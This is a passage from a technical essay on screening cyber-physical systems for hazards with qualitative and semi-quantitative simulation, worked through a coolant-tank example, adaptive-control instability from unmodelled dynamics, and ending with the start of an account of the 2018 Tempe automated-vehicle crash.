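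Say also found a mistake in one of QSIM's standard checks, which was supposed to be safe. In his example, someone pulls a small rock straight up at a steady speed near a lamppost. As the rock approaches the height of the lamp, its shadow moves away faster and faster, and the shadow is infinitely far away when the heights are equal. QSIM rejected this behaviour as impossible and printed nothing, because its check for products assumed that zero times anything is zero, which is wrong when the other factor is infinite. Say corrected the check, but his example is a good reason to test a filter on systems with known behaviour before relying on what it deletes.

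### Refining the model around a suspicious entry

Engineers can investigate one suspicious behaviour at a time instead of adding a general filter. They look for the missing detail that would rule it out, add that detail to the model and run the screen again. This is called counterexample-guided refinement because each suspicious behaviour is a possible counterexample to the claim that the system is safe.

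*Preliminary Risk and Mitigation Assessment in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Földvári, Brancati and Pataricza, 2023) describes a screening method for small and medium-sized companies, which seldom have security specialists. A program tries combinations of faults and cyberattacks on a coarse model of the plant and lists the ones that violate a safety requirement. The user then refines the model to eliminate false entries, or asks an expert to review them. Földvári and colleagues say that refinement replaces difficult expert decisions with simpler ones, and that the first, coarse round is guaranteed not to miss any attack that is really hazardous.

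Their example, a water tank with controlled inlet and outlet valves, shows how much that guarantee depends on the model. One requirement is that the tank must not overflow. An outlet valve stuck shut violates this requirement, but an inlet valve stuck open apparently does not, even when the operator's display has also failed. Presumably the outlet valve can open far enough to compensate, but only if it can pass as much water as the inlet lets in. In a plant with a smaller outlet, the overflow would be missing from the first list, and refinement would never find it because refinement only examines what is on the list.

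Refinement can also rule out a real hazard if the added detail is wrong. The analyst in the first section, for example, ruled out overflow by assuming that the valve acts instantly. Each refinement therefore needs evidence from the plant.

Engineers may also look for numerical values that reproduce a suspicious behaviour, as in the previous section. If they find some, the behaviour is not spurious, but even a thousand failed runs do not prove that it is spurious, because they may not have tried the right combination of values.

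### Expert review

Expert review is probably the fastest way to shorten a list of predicted behaviours, but it also probably carries the greatest risk of discarding a real hazard. An experienced engineer can recognise that a predicted behaviour breaks a conservation law even if the program has no filter for it. However, an engineer may also reject a behaviour because it has never happened at the plant, which is weak evidence that a newly trained controller won't cause it.

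Human teams also use rules of thumb to shorten their lists. In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues compared conventional HAZOP reports with the results of AutoHAZID, a program that imitates a HAZOP, and identified four heuristics that human teams used and the program lacked. A team's list may therefore be shorter than a program's partly because of the team's habits, and not because anyone has proved the extra entries impossible.

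A simple precaution is to let reviewers delete an entry only if they write down which constraint or physical law it breaks. "The operator would notice" does not qualify, because the operator is a safeguard that may fail. Such an entry should stay on the list with the safeguard noted next to it.

### Ranking by order of magnitude

HAZOPExpert, a program developed at Purdue University, uses rough sizes to prioritise predictions. Vaidhyanathan explains in *A model-based framework for automating HAZOP analysis of continuous process plants* that the program combines general cause-and-effect models of equipment with a particular plant's drawings and the properties of its materials.

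HAZOPExpert found the same hazards as human HAZOP teams, but *A semi-quantitative reasoning methodology for filtering and ranking HAZOP results in HAZOPExpert* (1996) reports that it typically listed many more causes and consequences. It did so because its logic was strictly qualitative. Venkatasubramanian (1997) describes a remedy that uses design specifications, normal operating conditions and material properties to filter and rank the consequences, and reports tests of HAZOPExpert on five industrial cases.

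In the coolant tank, condensation dripping from the lid and a jump in supply pressure both count as "more inflow". They look equally serious if we compare only the direction of change, but rough estimates of their size rank the condensation far lower.

Ranking keeps every entry, but a team that reads only the top twenty is in effect discarding the rest. Filtering by size can remove a real hazard if the sizes are wrong for the situation. Normal operating conditions are an especially poor basis for judging a learned controller. At 1.0 m, the tank's controller may easily compensate for a jump in pressure, so the jump would rank low. At 1.8 m, where the controller had no training data, the same jump could make the tank overflow. It is safer to use rough sizes only to decide the order in which people examine the entries.

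### How many reported hazards are false?

The clearest counts come from small textbook systems. For the frictionless spring, two of the three predicted behaviours are spurious after one swing, and 25 of the 26 after two. The share depends on how long the simulation runs, so a single percentage would mean little. In two other examples from Say, a ball thrown into the air and hot liquid cooling in a pipe, QSIM predicted three behaviours each time and only one was real.

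Comparable figures for whole plants are hard to find. HAZOPExpert's "much larger number" is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the extra causes and consequences may be real and the human team missed them. The same is true of the 367 potential hazards that HAZID listed for a gas-cleaning plant. To measure the rate, someone would have to identify the impossible entries, which is difficult; otherwise the program could have left them out. A company could still record how many entries its engineers later confirmed, refuted or left open, and after a few projects use those records to estimate how much work a list of 300 is likely to create.

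### Entries that nobody can settle

Engineers will be unable to reproduce some entries numerically or prove them impossible. They should keep these on the list as "possible" and treat them as real when writing the safety requirements. This takes some engineering time if a hazard turns out to be spurious, but deleting a real one may cause an accident. Beside each entry, they should record what they tried and what evidence would settle the question, so that the next team doesn't have to start over.

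Changing the design is sometimes easier than determining whether a predicted hazard is real. For the coolant tank, the float switch described earlier would prevent the predicted overflow even if the hazard is real, as long as the switch works and the valve closes in time.

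## Screening when parameters are uncertain

Many entries, such as the coolant tank's overflow, stay undecided because the engineers don't know a parameter's value. This is unhelpful but safe, since the list remains valid whatever outlet they buy. Uncertainty about a parameter starts to cause missed hazards when someone enters a number or range for it, because the model then excludes all other values.

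### Ranges and envelopes

A semi-quantitative model is a qualitative model with numerical ranges added. Kuipers describes two main ways to add them. Engineers can give a landmark, such as a tank's capacity, a range of 80 to 100 litres. Where they know only that a curve rises, such as outflow against level, they can draw two exact curves, called static envelopes, and state that the real one lies between them.

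QSIM lists the behaviours as before. An extension called Q2 then turns each behaviour into equations. If the level settles, for instance, inflow must equal outflow at the resting level. Q2 calculates ranges for the other quantities from the ranges it already has. When it gets two ranges for the same quantity, it keeps only the overlap. It repeats these steps until the ranges stop changing. If the two ranges do not overlap, no number can satisfy both, so Q2 deletes the behaviour.

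Kuipers demonstrates this on a tank with a constant inflow. The capacity is between 80 and 100 units, the inflow is between 4 and 8, and a pair of envelopes bounds the outflow. QSIM predicts the usual three behaviours, and Q2 rules out two of them, overflowing and settling exactly at the rim. The coverage guarantee still holds, but only for tanks whose real values lie within the stated ranges.

### The coolant tank with numbers

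Suppose that the engineers have chosen the valve and tested the controller, and that inflow is 0.30 − 0.10h. Outflow is kh, where k depends on the outlet. Both flows are in metres of level per minute, so the level changes at the rate

dh/dt = 0.30 − 0.10h − kh

and settles where this is zero, at h = 0.30/(0.10 + k).

The engineers estimate from a catalogue that k is between 0.04 and 0.08. The resting level is then between 1.67 m and 2.14 m, so overflow at 2.0 m is undecided, since it occurs only if k is below 0.05. The engineers then measure the outlet and narrow the range of k to between 0.055 and 0.08. The highest resting level is now 1.94 m, which rules out overflow.

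Q2 can derive the same conclusions from the flows at the rim. An overflow can occur only if the net flow there is positive, and the level can settle exactly at the rim only if the net flow is zero.

| What the engineers know | Inflow at the rim | Outflow at the rim | Net flow at the rim | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k is 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.02 | Undecided |
| k is 0.055 to 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.16 | −0.06 to −0.01 | Refuted |
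| k is 0.055 to 0.08, inflow is uncertain by 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.01 | Undecided |

The last row is included because a trained network is unlikely to follow a straight line exactly. With an envelope of 0.02 on either side of the line, overflow is undecided again, even with the measured outlet. An envelope of 0.01 is just narrow enough to refute overflow. The envelope must also hold all the way up to the rim. The controller in the earlier example that reopened the valve above 1.5 m would leave any such envelope at the levels that matter most.

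Ranges can also show how much time there is to react, which a purely qualitative list cannot. An empty tank fills fastest when k is 0.04, and even then takes about 19 minutes to reach the rim. Kuipers calls the curves of the highest and lowest possible level over time "dynamic envelopes". The tank's curves stay close together because it has only one variable. When several variables affect each other, the curves eventually spread so far apart that they no longer rule anything out.

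An "undecided" result has different practical meanings depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in a process and cannot be reduced, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. For a single tank, k is one number that nobody has measured, and measuring it settles the question. But if a company makes a thousand tanks with values of k spread evenly from 0.04 to 0.08, a quarter of them will overflow, and you would learn little about the rest by measuring one.

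### Why calculated ranges are often too wide

Q2 works on one equation at a time, so its ranges are wider than necessary. With k between 0.055 and 0.08, it gives a range of 1.40 m to 2.00 m for the level at which the tank settles, although the exact limits are 1.67 m and 1.94 m. Inflow and outflow both depend on the level, but Q2 calculates a separate range for each flow without requiring the level to be the same in both.

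One remedy is to divide the range. Between 1.40 m and 1.50 m, inflow is at least 0.15 and outflow is at most 0.12, so the level cannot settle there. Kuipers describes an extension called Q3 that does this by adding landmarks and moments in time. As the ranges and time steps shrink towards zero, its predictions converge to the exact solution.

The other remedy is to label each source of uncertainty and keep the label throughout the calculation. Radojicic, Grimm and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, write an uncertain quantity as a central value plus a multiple of each source, where each source e₁, e₂ and so on can be anything from −1 to 1. In their example,

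a = 1 + 2e₁

b = 2 − 2e₁ + e₂

a + b = 3 + e₂

The sum is between 2 and 4, because e₁ cancels. Someone who knew only that a is between −1 and 3 and b is between −1 and 5 would put the sum between −2 and 8.

The method also handles software that branches. Suppose a program takes the number 3 + e₁, where e₁ is between −1 and 1, and adds 10 if the number is greater than 3 or subtracts 10 otherwise. A single range for the result would run from −8 to 14 and include many impossible values. Radojicic and colleagues instead keep two ranges, 13 to 14 and −8 to −7, and record which values of e₁ lead to each.

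One test of this approach used a simulated water tank. The level falls by about 2 inches per second when the pump is off and rises by about 1 inch per second when it is on, and both rates are uncertain by 0.1. The sensor that signals a full tank may also fail. A separate supervising program checks every second whether the pump has been running for more than ten seconds, and if so limits how long it may run. Without the supervisor, a symbolic run covered 40 seconds of operation in 6.8 seconds of computing time, ended with 387 separate cases, and showed that the uncertain rates could lead to an error. With the supervisor and a failed sensor, the run took 30 seconds to compute and ended with 945 cases.

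Radojicic and colleagues give the tank's upper limit as 12 inches in one place and 15 in another, so the trial is better evidence that the method works than that this tank is safe. They also say the trial doesn't show how well the method works on large systems. Each additional uncertain rate adds a fixed amount of work, but each possible fault can double the number of cases. This could be a serious obstacle for learned controllers, because many neural networks consist of units that switch between two formulas. A hundred such units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, though most may never occur. For a large network, an envelope around the controller's whole response is probably more practical.

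The calculated ranges may still be too wide, particularly when the equations are nonlinear. For screening, this is better than ranges that are too narrow, which simulations with chosen values tend to produce.

### Programs that need exact values

Some screening programs cannot use parameter ranges, including the one described earlier that divides the state space into regions. Gueuziec (2024), in *Raisonnement qualitatif et conception de systèmes complexes* (the thesis mentioned earlier under its English title), reports that without parameter values the program can draw the regions but cannot determine the directions in which the system crosses between them.

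To find a direction, the program takes the expression p that is zero on the border and calculates how fast p changes as the system moves. This rate is called the Lie derivative:

L(p) = (∂p/∂x₁)(dx₁/dt) + (∂p/∂x₂)(dx₂/dt) + …

The sum has one term for each variable. For the tank's rim, p is h − 2.0 and its rate of change at the border is 0.10 − 2k. If k is below 0.05, this rate is positive and the level crosses the rim. If k is above 0.05, the level cannot reach the rim from below. The sign of the rate therefore cannot be determined without a value for k.

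QSIM would keep both directions and report overflow as undecided. Gueuziec's program needs a value to continue. If an engineer enters a reasonable guess of 0.06, the program finds no way across the rim and omits overflow from its list, although it would list overflow at 0.045. Anyone using such a program early in a design should therefore treat its list as valid only for the values entered. Gueuziec considers this the most important problem to solve, since qualitative reasoning is most useful when the parameters are not yet fixed.

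Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger, in *Qualitative Reasoning and Design Space Exploration*, propose a search that could help with screening when parameters are uncertain. It uses a solver to check whether any value in a range can satisfy a given condition. If none can, the search discards the whole range. Otherwise, it cuts the range in half and checks each half the same way, until the pieces are narrower than a chosen width. They had not yet tried the search on a real example.

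For the tank, the condition would be that inflow exceeds outflow at the rim, and the range would be 0.04 to 0.08. The solver would find no value that meets the condition between 0.06 and 0.08, then none between 0.05 and 0.06. All the remaining pieces would lie between 0.04 and 0.05, so the search would have found the values that lead to overflow without anyone picking a value to test.

The wording of the condition determines what the answers prove. A "no" means that no value in the piece meets the condition, while a "yes" means only that at least one value does. If the engineers ask whether the tank *can overflow*, each "no" proves that a piece is safe. If they ask whether it *can settle below the rim*, a piece with a "yes" may still contain values that make the tank overflow.

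### Hazards that a range can hide

Once the engineers have stated that k is between 0.055 and 0.08, the screen covers only that range. If the real value is 0.045, perhaps because the coolant is thicker in winter than it was on the day of the measurement, the level rises toward 2.07 m and the tank overflows. Q2's output would still be correct for the stated range, but it would give no warning of the overflow.

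Statistical ranges need particular care because Q2 treats their ends as absolute limits. Measurements are often reported as 95% confidence intervals, and if a model has six of these with independent errors, the chance that all six contain the real value is only about 74%. Kuipers names probabilities as an open research problem for semi-quantitative simulation because they seldom contradict a behaviour outright. They may make a behaviour very unlikely, but the program can't delete it without proof that it is impossible.

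The engineers can reduce this risk by recording the value at which a conclusion changes. "Overflow refuted" is less useful than "overflow refuted for k of at least 0.055, occurs below 0.05". The second version shows that an error of about 9% at the lower end of the range would bring the hazard back. Someone who later replaces the outlet can also check the new part without repeating the screen.

For some AI-controlled systems, nobody can state the ranges with much confidence. Pinto contrasts ordinary control systems, whose surroundings engineers can describe by limits on physical variables, with autonomous systems, whose surroundings are hard to bound during design. Engineers can sensibly give a range for the flow through an outlet, but would find it much harder to give one for everything a car's camera might see. Leaving out the unusual cases would make the ranges look more reliable than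 they are.

#### Parameters that drift

A range that is correct on the day of the screen can also become wrong within a year. If deposits slowly narrow the outlet, k might start at 0.07 and fall by 0.002 a month. The level in the tank would at first settle at 1.76 m, then rise a little each month and reach the rim after ten months.

Drift in k cannot make this tank overflow as long as k stays within its range, because the smallest allowed k gives the fastest rise at every level, and even that is not enough to reach the rim. In other systems, a changing parameter can cause growth that no constant value would, and a screen that tries each value but keeps it constant during the run can miss this. For example, a child can make a playground swing go higher by standing and crouching at the right moments, although the swing would die down if the child stayed in either position.

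Engineers can watch for drift once the plant is running. Kuipers describes SQUID, a program that compares sensor readings with a semi-quantitative model and either narrows the model's ranges or shows that the model no longer fits. For the coolant tank, k equals 0.30/h − 0.10 when the level is at rest. A resting level of 1.90 m means that k has dropped to about 0.058, which is close enough to 0.05 to justify cleaning the outlet. This assumes that the controller still responds as it did when the engineers tested it. If they have retrained it since, the higher level might come from the valve.

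A related program, MIMIC, tracks several models at once, including models of possible faults, and starts before the readings have ruled out normal operation. Kuipers writes that this is meant to keep operators from holding on to one explanation until it is too late to correct the problem, as in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

#### Hazards that depend on timing

The range for the resting level applies to an undisturbed tank. When the machine stops drawing coolant during a tool change, outflow drops to zero, but the controller still admits coolant and the level climbs towards 3.0 m. If k is 0.055, the tank was resting at 1.94 m and overflows after about 37 seconds. If k is 0.08, it was resting at 1.67 m and overflows after nearly three minutes.

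A pause of 30 seconds is therefore safe for every k in the range, and a pause of four minutes overflows every tank. Between these lengths, the outcome depends on k. The earlier calculation ruled out overflow, but its model did not include a pause. It also omitted the valve's lag, another timing effect. If the engineers add a pause but leave its length open, overflow correctly becomes undecided. They can then use TeQSIM, described earlier, to limit when the pause begins and ends.

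The symbolic method also has difficulty with timing. Radojicic and colleagues limit their tool to models in which the order and times of events do not depend on the calculated values. If an uncertain reading determined whether a piece of software runs, the tool would have to run it and not run it at the same moment, a problem they had not fully solved. Their simulator also checks the level at fixed intervals by default, so it could miss a brief peak between checks.

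### Values at which the behaviour changes

At k = 0.05, the tank's behaviour changes from settling at a steady level to overflowing. Such a value is easy to find when the model is a single equation, but in systems with more variables, the behaviour can change qualitatively at a value nobody has calculated.

For the Brusselator, the chemical reaction from the first section, the switching value is b = 1 + a. Reactions that settle and reactions that cycle forever pass through the same regions in the same order, as Gueuziec points out. Near equilibrium, the size of the swings is multiplied over a time t by

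e^((b − 1 − a)t/2)

With a = 1 and b = 1.9, the swings shrink by about 5% per unit of time and the reaction settles. With b = 2.1, they grow by about 5% per unit of time until the reaction reaches a lasting cycle. If the engineers know only that b is between 1.9 and 2.1, they can't tell whether the reaction will settle or cycle. If they analyse only their best estimate, 1.9, they miss the possibility of cycling.

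Gueuziec proposes checking small zones around the equilibrium. The system settles if it can enter zones of every size and cannot leave those that are small enough. However, this check also needs parameter values, so it does not help with a range that includes the switching value.

Simplifying a model can move a switching value. The Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a system that can cycle by itself, has these equations in Gueuziec and colleagues' version, with their parameter written here as b:

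dx/dt = 10(y + x − x³/3)

dy/dt = b − x − ¾y

The resting point is unstable when b is below about 0.46 and stable when b is above it, according to a standard stability calculation. In his thesis, Gueuziec simplifies the equations by dropping terms that are small compared with the others, with a cut-off of one half. He compares the simplified and full versions in one run that cycled and one that settled, and the simplified version gives the right kind of behaviour both times. But he warns that it can give wrong trajectories when b is close to the switching value.

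At b = 0.48, for example, the full equations have a stable resting point near x = 0.98 and y = −0.67. Since b is slightly less than half of x there, the simplification drops it. The other two terms, −0.98 and +0.50, then add up to −0.48 without b to balance them, so y keeps falling and the system cannot rest at that point. A cut-off of one quarter would have kept b, and Gueuziec reports that this stricter setting almost removed the visible difference between the curves in his runs.

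### An ammonia reactor that suddenly stops

A switching value can make the results of a computer-aided HAZOP depend heavily on the model's parameters. In *Automated Model-based HAZOP Study in Process Hazard Analysis*, Janošovský, Labovský and Jelemenský (2016) connected a commercial process simulator to a program that changes one input at a time and records the consequences in a HAZOP table. Each deviation has a size, unlike a guide word such as "less".

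One study used a model of an ammonia plant in which the hot product warms part of the incoming feed. The feed normally arrives at 250 °C, and the study varied it from 175 °C to 325 °C. As the feed became cooler, the plant at first produced more ammonia. At about 18% below normal, or 205 °C, the reaction stopped, production fell by 99.5%, and the reactor needed a new start-up. A HAZOP team that asked only about "less temperature" could therefore answer that production rises or that it collapses, and either would be correct for some size of deviation. A test at 225 °C alone would have shown only the rise.

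Production also fell by more than 97% when the feed pressure was 40% too low or the ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen was 54% too high. These limits come from a single set of model parameters. Janošovský and colleagues warn that uncertainty in any input parameter can significantly change the results, and that a model-based HAZOP depends strongly on the choice of model. They cite a 2010 study of this problem in an industrial ammonia reactor, by Laššák, Labovský and Jelemenský, but do not calculate how much their own 18% limit would change.

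An engineer using such a table should therefore treat 205 °C as an estimate. If the real limit were 220 °C, a drop of 12% would stop the reaction, and a team that had accepted drops of up to 15% as harmless would have missed this hazard. Repeating the analysis with the least certain parameters at both ends of their ranges would give a first idea of how far the limit can move, although the worst case may lie in between.

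## Looking for what the model leaves out

After measuring the outlet, the engineers could refute overflow for every k between 0.055 and 0.08. That conclusion assumes the valve moves instantly. If the real valve is slow, the tank can overflow with k well inside that range, and the program's output will not change.

QSIM and Q2 check behaviours against the model, not the plant, so a missing physical effect causes no error message, empty range or extra "undecided" entry. The coverage guarantee still holds for systems that match the model, but this tank does not match it.

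### A slow valve

Suppose that k is 0.06, the tank is empty and the valve is closed when the engineers switch the controller on. With an instant valve, the level follows

dh/dt = 0.30 − 0.10h − 0.06h

and approaches 0.30/0.16 = 1.875 m from below. It cannot overshoot, so there are always at least 12.5 cm to spare.

Now suppose that the valve has a lag of 10 minutes, which means that the inflow q moves towards the value the controller commands at a rate of one tenth of the remaining difference per minute:

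dq/dt = (0.30 − 0.10h − q)/10

dh/dt = q − 0.06h

Combining the two gives

d²h/dt² + 0.16 dh/dt + 0.016h = 0.03

The resting level is still 1.875 m, but this is the equation of a damped oscillator. Its natural frequency is √0.016, or about 0.126 radians per minute, and its damping ratio ζ is 0.16/(2 × 0.126), or about 0.63. When ζ is below 1 and the system starts from rest, it overshoots by a fraction

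e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

of the resting level, which here is about 7.7%. The level would peak near 2.02 m, so the tank overflows, after about 28 minutes. This happens because the valve is still closing when the level passes 1.875 m, and the tank is getting more coolant than the controller has asked for.

Ten minutes is very slow for a valve, but the tank is also slow, taking 6.25 minutes to cover 63% of the distance to its resting level. A tank that fills in seconds would have the same problem with a valve that takes seconds.

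A longer lag isn't always worse.

| Valve lag | Peak level if the rim were higher | Overflow at 2.0 m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.875 m | No |
| 5 minutes | 1.94 m | No |
| 10 minutes | 2.02 m | Yes |
| 17 minutes | 2.04 m | Yes |
| 40 minutes | 1.98 m | No |

A very slow valve that starts closed also opens slowly, so the tank fills gradually. Overflow occurs only for lags between about 8 and 34 minutes, and an engineer who tested only lags of 5 and 40 minutes would miss it. If the valve instead starts open at the setting for an empty tank, a lag of 5 minutes is enough to raise the level to 2.02 m.

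The lag also changes which outlets are safe. With the 10-minute lag and the valve initially closed, the tank overflows if k is below about 0.061, rather than 0.05, so it can overflow in part of the range that the engineers had measured and cleared.

Ordinary monitoring won't reveal the lag, because both models have the same resting level. An engineer who calculates k from a steady reading of 1.875 m gets the correct value, 0.06, and sees no sign that anything is missing.

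### A late reading

A delay in the level reading causes a different problem. Suppose that the valve is instant again, but the controller receives each reading T minutes late:

dh/dt = 0.30 − 0.10h(t − T) − 0.06h(t)

Let x be a small deviation from 1.875 m. Then

dx/dt = −0.10x(t − T) − 0.06x(t)

At the border between swings that die out and swings that grow, x oscillates at a constant size with some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation into the equation gives two conditions:

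ω² = 0.10² − 0.06²

cos(ωT) = −0.6

So ω is 0.08 radians per minute and T is about 27.7 minutes. Small swings around the resting level die out if the delay is shorter than T. If it is longer, they grow until coolant spills, at first with a period of roughly 79 minutes.

The tank can overflow at delays well below that limit, though. When it fills from empty, the controller receives a reading of zero for the first T minutes and keeps the inflow at 0.30. At that rate the level reaches the rim after 8.5 minutes, so any longer delay spills coolant on the first fill. An engineer who checks only whether the swings die out would correctly call a delay of 20 minutes stable, but might wrongly conclude that the tank is safe.

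A lag is a poor substitute for a delay in this kind of check. In this tank, a single lag never makes the swings grow, however long it is, and neither do two equal lags in a row.

Retraining can make a delay more dangerous. Suppose a new version of the controller sets the inflow to 0.60 − 0.26h. The resting level is still 1.875 m, but the swings grow once the delay exceeds about 7.1 minutes. In the model without a delay, the new version looks like an improvement because the tank settles twice as fast.

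### Controllers that were proven stable

The best-known failure of this kind comes from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when it began partly with autopilots for aircraft that had to fly in very different conditions. The early "MIT rule" for adjusting the settings could cause instability. Researchers replaced it with rules they could prove stable, and had proofs for several by the end of the 1970s.

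These proofs covered parameter uncertainty but not unmodelled dynamics. They assumed that the real plant belonged to the set of models the designer considered, which *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the "ideal case".

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens outside the ideal case. The designer of their controller believes that the output y responds to the command u according to

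dy/dt = −y + 2u

In the simulated plant, the command first passes through a fast, well-damped part that the designer has left out:

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u

dy/dt = −y + 2v

For slow signals, v is almost equal to u. The fast part only adds a delay of about 0.13 seconds to a plant that takes about a second to respond, so most engineers would readily leave it out.

The controller has two adjustable gains. One multiplies the reference signal, which the output is meant to follow, and the other multiplies the measured output. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal it multiplies, where the error is the difference between the measured output and an ideal response. Rohrs and colleagues tried several test signals:

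| Reference signal | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Seems to settle, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the complete plant lags half a cycle (180 degrees) behind its command, so a correction that should oppose a swing reinforces it instead. The error grows, the controller increases its gains in response, and the larger gains make the swing worse. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, so this doesn't happen.

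The last two runs are more worrying because they need no special frequency. A short calculation for a constant disturbance shows why they fail. Let K be the strength of the feedback from the measured output. The designer's simplified plant is stable for any positive K, but the complete plant becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17. The controller is meant to bring the measured output to zero, but for a given K the output settles at 3/(1 + 2K), which is never zero. K therefore keeps growing, at a rate equal to the square of the remaining error. On this estimate it passes 17 after roughly 800 seconds, and until then the output looks steady.

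A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long. Filtering the signals did not prevent the failure either. None of the adaptive systems they analysed could stop the drift when the reference was constant, and many plants normally run with a constant reference.

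In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive control methods could not be serious practical alternatives to other kinds of control. By 1985 they accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### How researchers answered Rohrs

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, wrote in a commentary in the same issue as the 1985 paper that the argument about growing gains missed part of the problem. A constant reference provides only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. All the pairs of gains along a line therefore fit the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller along that line until it reaches a pair at which the fast dynamics make the system unstable.

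Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data". His remedy was richer excitation, which means varying the reference signal enough to determine both gains. A large enough sine wave would do this if its frequency were low enough not to disturb the fast dynamics. If engineers cannot choose the reference, the controller can monitor how informative its data are, and add small test signals or stop adapting when the data are poor.

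Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation could help, but pointed out that the sine waves that destabilised their controller also met the usual definition of sufficient excitation. The extra signal has to be concentrated at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Even then, the system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

The alternative is to change the rule that adjusts the gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages a model from fitting its data with extreme parameter values. One of the simplest changes is to limit the gain. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, for a class of plants that includes the one in Rohrs's example, a suitable limit keeps every signal bounded whatever the reference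 signal.

Choosing the limit still requires some knowledge of what the model leaves out. The limit must let the gain rise far enough to control the plant for every possible value of its uncertain constant, but not so far that the fast dynamics become unstable. More parameter uncertainty raises the lower bound on the limit, and slower unmodelled dynamics usually reduce the upper one. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no limit is suitable. A bounded level does not grow forever, but it can still peak at 2.5 m and overflow the tank.

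A model that contains a neural network can still leave out part of the plant's behaviour. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller stays stable as long as the unmodelled part of the plant is below a threshold. A deeper or wider network may shrink the unmodelled part by describing the plant more accurately. But it can also respond more steeply to small changes in its inputs, which can lower the threshold. A better fit to the data therefore does not by itself show that the controller is more robust.

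Many learned controllers stop learning before installation, so their gains cannot drift as the gains in Rohrs's simulations did. But training can still give them gains that are too high. If engineers train a controller in a simulator where the valve responds instantly, and reward it for settling quickly, nothing in the training discourages a steep response like that of the retrained controller above.

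### A ball bouncing in the wind

In *Qualitative Tendencies for Hybrid System Simulation*, Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger show that the size of an effect is not always a good guide to whether it can be left out of a model, although engineers often omit effects because they are small. They propose rules for replacing a regularly oscillating term with its average. The term's period must be short compared with the time studied, and its deviation from the average must be small compared with the usual size of the quantities in the model.

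They test this on a ball that bounces along a flat floor in a gusty wind. Its horizontal position x and height y follow

dx/dt = 10(1 + 0.5 sin 10t)

d²y/dt² = −g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The gusts contribute 5 sin 10t to the horizontal speed, half as much at their peak as the steady wind, but they average zero. When Gueuziec and colleagues removed them, the ball followed almost the same path for the full seven seconds.

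This isn't surprising, because adding up the gusts over time shows that they never shift the ball by more than 1 m, while it travels about 70 m. On a flat floor, the wind also doesn't affect when the ball bounces or how high.

They then made the floor wavy and used a much weaker gust of 0.5 sin 15t. By the same calculation, this gust moves the ball by less than 7 cm before the first bounce. But on a wavy floor, a ball that lands a few centimetres away hits a different slope and leaves in a different direction, so its next landing point is even further off. The paths with and without the gust separated soon after the first bounce.

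The gust on the wavy floor was a tenth as strong as the one on the flat floor, yet leaving it out ruined the prediction. Gueuziec and colleagues conclude that engineers need to know how sensitive a system is before they simplify it. An engineer who had justified leaving wind out of the model for the flat floor would have had to check again when the floor changed.

The simplification has a limit even on the flat floor. When the gusts were four times as strong as the original ones, they still averaged zero, but the simplified ball was sometimes at the opposite point of its bounce from the real ball when both were at the same place along the floor.

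Random terms are riskier to average because, as Gueuziec notes in his thesis, they can have rare peaks far above their usual size. He also warns that small errors can accumulate over a long run, and that a wrong sign in a qualitative model does more harm than a slightly wrong number. His cautious rule for polynomials is to drop terms only in regions where one remaining term is much larger than all the others, so that the sign cannot change.

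The distance to the nearest hazard also matters. Suppose a pump makes the coolant tank's inflow vary by ±0.05 m per minute over a one-minute cycle. The level moves by about 0.8 cm in either direction. An engineer can ignore this if the level rests at 1.875 m, but not if it rests half a centimetre below the rim.

### Situations missing from the model

A model can contain all the relevant physics of a vehicle and still leave out something that happens on the road. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) discusses unmodelled dynamics in control and unseen data in machine learning as two kinds of unforeseen perturbation. A guarantee based on the model covers neither, and the system gives no warning when either occurs. Engineers can usually measure unmodelled dynamics such as a valve's lag, but nobody can tell how many road situations are missing from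 a list.

#### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system developed by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed the road with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The official investigation report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

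The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB findings reported by Fortune (2019). At 39 mph, the speed at which it hit her, the car would cover almost 100 metres in that time. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to KPBS (2019), it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to brake safely.

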